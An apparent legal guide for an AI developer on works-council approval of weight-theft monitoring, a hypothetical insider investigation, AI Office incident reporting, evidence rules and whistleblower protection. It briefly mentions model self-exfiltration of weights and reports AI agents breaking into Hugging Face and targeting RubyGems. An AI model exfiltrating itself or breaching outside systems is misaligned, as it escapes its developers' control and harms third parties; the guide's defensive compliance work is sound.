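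German law sets no time limit for negotiations with a council or for a conciliation board's decision. In the Workday case, the company and its council took more than 18 months to get from an interim agreement, signed on 3 July 2017, to the final one, signed on 23 January 2019. That case involved a personnel system for a whole workforce, and agreeing on an access log for a few dozen people should be much quicker. The calendar below assumes 14 weeks for talks, 14 for conciliation and four for installation, but these are guesses, and a company with a difficult relationship with its council should allow more.

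| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2027 | The company gives the German and Dutch councils its draft rules and impact assessment, and talks begin |
| 31 May 2027 | If talks have failed, the company calls the conciliation board in Germany and applies to the court in the Netherlands; it also starts the French consultation |
| End of July 2027 | The French consultation ends, if the committee has appointed an expert |
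| 6 September 2027 | The conciliation board decides; the company notifies the Commission and starts installing the tools |
| 4 October 2027 | Deadline for confirming the framework; the tools start running and training begins |
| 11 October 2027 | Latest date for giving the AI Office access to the framework |
| 22 March 2028 | Two weeks before release, the Code's other deadline for confirming the framework |
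| 5 April 2028 | Release |

The talks have to begin 28 weeks before the notification. If the company waited to start them until it notified the Commission, the same steps would take until mid-April 2028. By then the model would have been trained and released without the alerts covering the staff in Munich.

The Code gives companies some flexibility despite its deadlines. According to Samwald and colleagues, the framework contains a high-level description of "implemented and planned" measures. A company still in talks with its works council can therefore describe its copying alerts as planned and update the framework later. It must not describe them as already running, and the Model Report that accompanies the release must list the measures in place.

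That solves the reporting problem, but the weights need protection in the meantime. The company could try for an interim agreement that covers only the access log and expires after six months. If that fails too, it can keep the Munich staff on the restricted interface until the board decides. It should explain the security reason clearly, or staff may see the restriction as a punishment for having a council.

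### Delay and acceptance

Employers' lawyers complain that co-determination over software has gone too far. The law firm Luther writes that some councils obstruct on principle and exercise their rights as an end in itself. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour, and warns of disadvantages in international competition. If the test is whether software can be used for monitoring, a council can claim a say in almost every security product a developer buys.

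This criticism is partly justified for a developer of AI models, because its tools and the threats to them change every few months. A rule that covers both a Facebook page and a copying alert doesn't distinguish between minor and serious risks. But employers cause some of the delay themselves, for example by buying the software before showing the council a finished system. A narrow log with a clear purpose also leaves much less to argue about than "security monitoring" in general.

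In the Workday case, the chair of the works council objected to the extra data going to the United States. A data protection authority might never have noticed the transfer. A council that receives the number of false alarms every six months can also ask why the company still uses a rule that has never caught anyone.

Councils may also make staff more willing to accept monitoring. An engineer who suspects that managers use the log to measure working hours has a reason to avoid it, for instance by keeping files on a private laptop, which makes theft harder to detect. A ban on using the log to measure hours is more believable if elected colleagues can check that managers follow it. The effect is hard to measure, and some employees will dislike the log whoever has approved it.

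A council can also be too weak to provide much of a check. Eurofound's older account of Austria found that employees and works councils did not make full use of the law on electronic surveillance, often because they lacked expertise. A council that signs whatever it receives is a risk to the company too, because since the CJEU's ruling a court can disregard an unlawful clause years later. The company therefore has an interest in paying for an independent expert for the council at the start of the talks. German law already presumes that the council needs one if it has to assess a tool that uses AI.

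## Investigating a suspected insider

An alert about copied weights starts several legal deadlines, and some expire before the company can know what happened. Suppose the hypothetical developer's copying alert goes off on Monday 8 November 2027, five weeks after the company switched the tool on in Munich. An engineer's account has sent 120 gigabytes from the weights store to a laptop that isn't in the company's registry.

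### Monday: containing the copy

Even the narrow alert in the earlier example caused between four and five false alarms for each real theft, so based on the alert alone, the chance of theft is just under one in five. The security officers should first look for an ordinary explanation, such as an approved transfer to a new machine that nobody has registered yet. They should also check whether the engineer sent the file herself or an AI agent sent it using her account.

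The company can cut her access to the weights while it checks. If she is innocent, she loses a few hours' work. Suspending her is a bigger step. German employees have a right to do their work as well as to be paid for it, so the employer needs a strong reason, such as a well-founded suspicion of serious misconduct, and normally has to keep paying her. The company could move her to the restricted interface instead. In France, an employer that suspects gross misconduct can order a provisional suspension (*mise à pied conservatoire*) while it opens disciplinary proceedings.

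Cutting off her access doesn't recover the copy, and the company may not seize or search a laptop that belongs to her. It can ask her to hand the laptop over, apply for an urgent court order to protect its trade secrets, or file a criminal complaint, after which prosecutors can seek a search warrant. Asking her right away makes sense if the facts suggest carelessness, but if they suggest that she has a buyer, the company should speak to the police first, because a question from the security team would give her time to pass the file on.

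The officers also need to save the evidence before it is deleted at the end of its normal retention period. Two of them should copy the relevant log entries together and record a checksum, a short code computed from the copy that lets them detect later changes to it. They should also save anything that could clear her, such as a message in which a manager asked for a backup. The company can preserve her mailbox without opening it and decide later whether it has grounds to read her messages.

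### Tuesday: how much suspicion a search requires

By Tuesday the officers have found no approval or ticket for the transfer. Under section 26(1), second sentence, of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an employer may use staff data to uncover a crime only if documented facts support the suspicion, the search is necessary, and the employee's interests do not outweigh the employer's (Heuking, *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings*, 2026, a law firm's commentary). An unapproved transfer of a known file to an unknown laptop is such a fact, but a high score from a behaviour tool is not. Because of the doubts about the first sentence of the same subsection, the company should check that the search also passes the legitimate-interests test.

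In a 2019 judgment (2 AZR 426/18), the Federal Labour Court accepted that measures milder than covert monitoring may need no suspicion based on facts, according to lecture slides from the University of Göttingen. Such measures can include opening work files that nobody has marked as private.

A mailbox is more sensitive. Heuking advises employers to try logs, metadata, business documents and interviews with other people first, and to read e-mail only if the investigation requires it. The server log already shows which account copied the file, so the company doesn't need her e-mail to prove the transfer, but it might need it to find out whether somebody else has the weights. That search could cover messages sent to outside addresses in the past month that mention the model's code name, and should not extend to a years-old archive, as Piaggio's did.

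Before anyone opens a message, the company should write down its reason for searching, its legal basis, the less intrusive steps it considered, the search terms, who may read the results and how it will handle private messages. In Germany, a company that tolerates private e-mail on work accounts takes an extra risk, because the country's highest courts have not yet decided whether telecommunications secrecy applies in that case.

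Secretly recording the engineer's screen would be hard to justify even with this much suspicion. The log already records the transfer, and the copy remains outside the company while the monitoring continues. Covert monitoring might help identify an accomplice, but the police have better powers for that.

### Thursday: the interview

German law lets an employer dismiss someone for proven misconduct or on strong suspicion of it. A dismissal on suspicion is valid only if objective facts make serious misconduct highly likely, the employer has done what it reasonably can to clarify them, and the employee has had a chance to respond. The Federal Labour Court normally expects the employer to hear the employee within a week of learning the facts.

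The company interviews the engineer on Thursday. It has to give her specifics, such as the file, the time and the device, because she can't answer a general accusation of disloyalty. If she wants a lawyer present, the company should agree. It should take written minutes, since secretly recording the conversation is a crime in Germany. The most urgent questions are where the copy is now and who else has had access to it.

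Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the engineer can ask for a copy of her data, including the log entries and the investigators' notes about her. The company has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. It may withhold details if disclosing them would harm others, such as the name of a colleague who reported her. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that a man could learn when and why employees had looked at his data, but normally not who they were.

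### The deadlines side by side

| Step | Time limit | Last day in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach | Thursday 11 November |
| Initial report to the AI Office, if the Code requires one | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | Saturday 13 November |
| Informing the German works council | Early enough to give it 3 days to respond | Friday 19 November |
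| Summary dismissal in Germany | 2 weeks after learning the decisive facts | Thursday 25 November |
| Opening disciplinary proceedings, if she worked in Paris | 2 months after learning of the misconduct | 8 January 2028 |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach applies only if personal data leaked, but model weights can contain such data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a thief could extract personal data from the weights, the company has to notify the authority unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It can send an incomplete notice and add to it later.

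The Code writes "business days" where it means them, so it is safest to count weekends towards the five days.

In Germany, the two-week deadline for dismissal without notice starts when a person with the power to dismiss knows the decisive facts, though a prompt investigation postpones the start. Here the company learns the last of those facts at the interview on 11 November, so it has until 25 November. If the security team in San Francisco had left the alert unread for a month because of poor organisation, a court might decide that the company should have known earlier. A company that misses the deadline can still try to dismiss the employee with notice.

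The works council has three days to comment on a summary dismissal, which don't extend the two-week deadline. The council can object but can't block the dismissal, unless the engineer is one of its members. If the company doesn't consult the council properly, the dismissal is void. The company should tell the council that the dismissal rests on both the act and the suspicion, in case a court finds the act unproven. The dismissal letter must be on paper, signed by hand, and reach her by the 25th, so an e-mail that evening wouldn't meet the deadline.

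The French limit is longer, but it applies only to starting proceedings. The employer must then invite the employee to an interview at least five working days ahead, and any dismissal must follow within one month after the interview. In practice, an employer that alleges gross misconduct must act much faster, because it is claiming that the employee can't stay even for a notice period.

### Whether theft by a person is reportable

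It isn't clear that the developer has to report this theft to the AI Office. Measure 9.3's five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a signatory's model "(directly or indirectly) led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines exfiltration as the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor" accessing or transferring the weights from secure storage.

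The best argument for reporting is that the glossary mentions an unauthorised actor, which it would have little reason to do if only a model's own escape counted. The engineer fits that description because she had permission to read the weights but not to move them to a private laptop. A stolen copy is also equally dangerous whoever moved it.

But when an employee steals a model by copying a file, the model does nothing to cause the theft. Measure 9.2 calls for a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs leading to the incident, and in this case there are none. *Recital 115* of the AI Act also ties the duty to report to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property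 or the environment. Theft of weights isn't on that list, unless losing them counts as harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only high-risk AI systems and not the duty on general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

If the engineer had told an agent running on the company's own model to copy the file, the model would clearly have been involved, and the theft would be reportable on either reading. This is another reason to find out on Monday who moved the file.

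The known cases all concern AI agents. OpenAI formally reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It did not formally report another incident in which, according to independent researchers, its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

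A developer in this position should report. Recital (j) of the Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the developer may leave gaps in the report as long as it records them. If it does not report and the AI Office reads the glossary literally, it will have broken a commitment on the risk that the Commissioner named as the main concern.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available material, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate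 or final, so the company should write this at the top. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It will find it hard to call the incident resolved while the copy is still missing.

None of this requires the engineer's name, which the company can redact under Measure 9.2. The description "an employee with read access" is enough for the AI Office. Union law also takes precedence over the Code's five-year retention period for incident documents, so the company can delete the name earlier and keep the technical record.

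If the system had blocked the transfer, the case would probably be a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The five-day deadline wouldn't apply, but the company might have to update its Model Report if the attempt exposed a security weakness.

### Evidence the company should not have gathered

If an officer searched the engineer's mailbox without writing down a reason and found a message to a buyer, the search would be unlawful, but a German labour court might still consider the message as evidence.

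In 2 AZR 296/22, a foundry accused a worker of leaving before an overtime shift on 2 June 2018 and claiming to have worked it. The foundry relied on footage from a visible camera at the gate. The worker objected that the camera wasn't meant for monitoring staff and that, according to a sign, recordings would be deleted after 96 hours. Germany's Federal Labour Court allowed the footage in June 2023, according to the EU fundamental rights agency's summary, *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22* (2023). When open surveillance captures intentional misconduct, the court would consider excluding the evidence only if the surveillance seriously violated the employee's rights and damages and fines were wholly insufficient as sanctions. In February 2024, the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint about the judgment, according to the case history in Omnilex's *Offene Videoüberwachung*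 (2023).

The CJEU reached a similar result on 18 June 2026 in *NTH Haustechnik* (C-484/24). A heating company had entered the private eBay account of a former employee, the director's ex-wife, to prove that she had sold its goods. She said that the director had reported her phone lost and used a new SIM card to change her password. The company said that her login details were on its own computers. The CJEU found no general ban in the GDPR on using unlawfully obtained data in court, as ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains. National law, including case law, must set out clearly and foreseeably when courts may use such evidence, and judges must limit the personal data in the case file to what is necessary. But the CJEU corrected the Federal Labour Court by holding that the GDPR's exception to erasure for legal claims is not a legal basis for using the data, as datenrecht.ch's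 *EuGH Rs. C-484/24 i.S. NTH Haustechnik* notes.

For the engineer in Munich, the announced access log is almost certainly admissible, even if the company kept an entry a month too long. Evidence from a secret keylogger installed before the company suspected anyone would probably be inadmissible, as it was in a 2017 case. A clause in the works agreement that bars the log from court wouldn't make it inadmissible, because the Federal Labour Court decided in the foundry case that employers and works councils cannot create such a bar. Betriebs-Berater (2023), a German law journal, lists this among the points of the judgment.

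French courts used to reject unfairly obtained evidence in civil cases. On 22 December 2023 the Court of Cassation, sitting in full, abandoned that rule in a dispute over an employer's secret recordings of conversations with an employee. Judges now ask whether the evidence is indispensable for proving the claim and whether the intrusion is strictly proportionate. If a server log is enough to prove the company's claim, a French court could therefore reject e-mails taken from the suspect's mailbox because they are not indispensable.

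If the search was unlawful, the engineer can claim damages and the data protection authority can fine the company, even if the company wins the dismissal case.

### If the suspicion proves wrong

The engineer may turn out to have copied the file to a new work laptop that the IT department forgot to register. The company then has to decide what to keep in her personnel file.

An old suspicion can harm an employee's career, as it did for a Bulgarian police officer whose colleagues arrested him over a robbery in 2016. The victims didn't recognise him, investigators found none of his fingerprints, and the authorities released him without charge after 24 hours. His suspect status stayed in his personnel file, and the ministry repeatedly refused to promote him because of it. In *Darashev* (C-312/24), decided on 4 June 2026, the CJEU accepted that a state may have reason to record such information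 to protect the integrity of the police, but only under a clear, foreseeable and proportionate legal rule. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that the court classed the information as criminal-offence data under Article 10 of the GDPR, even though nobody had established that he committed the offence.

An AI developer cannot rely on any law on staff integrity. If it files a criminal complaint against an engineer and prosecutors drop the case, it should remove the record that she was a suspect from her personnel file. It can keep a record that a laptop was not listed in the registry, since that is the fault it needs to fix.

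### When the copied files are evidence for a regulator

Suppose instead that the engineer admits copying the weights on purpose. She has also saved 40 megabytes of test reports with them. She says the reports prove that the company left a dangerous result out of the Model Report for a model it already sells. She says she intends to send everything to the AI Office.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through work. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong, and their motive is irrelevant. They can go to the authorities without telling the company first, and a report to an EU body such as the AI Office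 gets the same protection as one to a national authority. Since November 2025, the AI Office has run a whistleblower channel that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. A confidentiality clause in an employment contract can't take these rights away.

What she said in the interview may count as a report even before she contacts the AI Office, because the directive's definition of internal reporting includes spoken information.

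Measure 8.3 of the Code lists, as one possible indicator of a "healthy risk culture", not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Its examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations. But because this is only a possible indicator, it gives an engineer no claim in court. An engineer who considers a model dangerous but can't point to a breach of the law therefore has much weaker protection than one who can.

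The directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Its recitals expressly cover people who copy documents they could lawfully read, even if their contract forbids copying.

| What the engineer does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Tells the AI Office about the missing result | Protected, if she has reasonable grounds |
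| Copies test reports that she may read at work, to support the report | Usually protected |
| Breaks into a colleague's account to get them | The report remains protected, but prosecutors can charge her for the break-in |
| Copies the weights to a private laptop | Very unlikely to be protected |

She would have to argue that she needed the weights to reveal the breach. The test reports show what the company knew, and the weights add little. If the AI Office wants to test the model, the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to it. Whatever her intentions, keeping the weights on her laptop exposes them to anyone who steals or hacks it. The company can therefore act on the copying of the weights, but it has to leave her report out of the decision.

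If a whistleblower who reported to the AI Office has also copied model weights, the company will find it difficult to prove that it dismissed her for the copying. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the company must prove that it had other, justified reasons. The two-week limit for dismissal keeps running, so the company can't wait until the AI Office has examined her claims. It should give the report to someone outside the security team and judge the copying on its facts alone. A record of how it treated earlier cases would help, but if it only warned a colleague who took weights home to finish an experiment, dismissing the whistleblower will look like retaliation.

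The company also needs to recover the weights without destroying her evidence. Ordering her to wipe the laptop could obstruct the report. An independent lawyer could instead hold the laptop, confirm that the weights are gone and keep the test reports safe.

### Keeping the insider programme away from people who report

A programme that monitors only the weights will rarely expose a whistleblower. The draft alert responds to transfers of more than 20 gigabytes, so 40 megabytes of test reports would not trigger it. The risk of exposure grows with each tool that monitors documents, printing or web traffic. If a company uses such tools for other reasons, it should exclude its internal reporting channel and the AI Office's website from the monitoring. Otherwise the security team can see who visited them, even if the report is anonymous.

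Investigators need a similar limit on their searches. They shouldn't search for terms such as "AI Office" or "whistleblower", and if they come across a report, they should stop reading and pass it to the person who runs the reporting channel. Under the directive, only the staff who handle reports may know a reporter's identity, unless the reporter agrees to wider disclosure or the law requires it. The company therefore normally may not tell its head of security who complained to the regulator.

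Staff also need a lawful way to secure evidence. An engineer who fears that someone will delete a test report has a reason to take it home, and may take far more than the report. The company could let her ask the reporting office to preserve a specific file in a sealed archive that her managers can't open or delete. Measure 8.3 suggests informing workers about the whistleblower policy every year. The company could use that notice to explain the archive, give the address of the AI Office's channel, and tell staff they don't need to take the weights to report a problem with the model.
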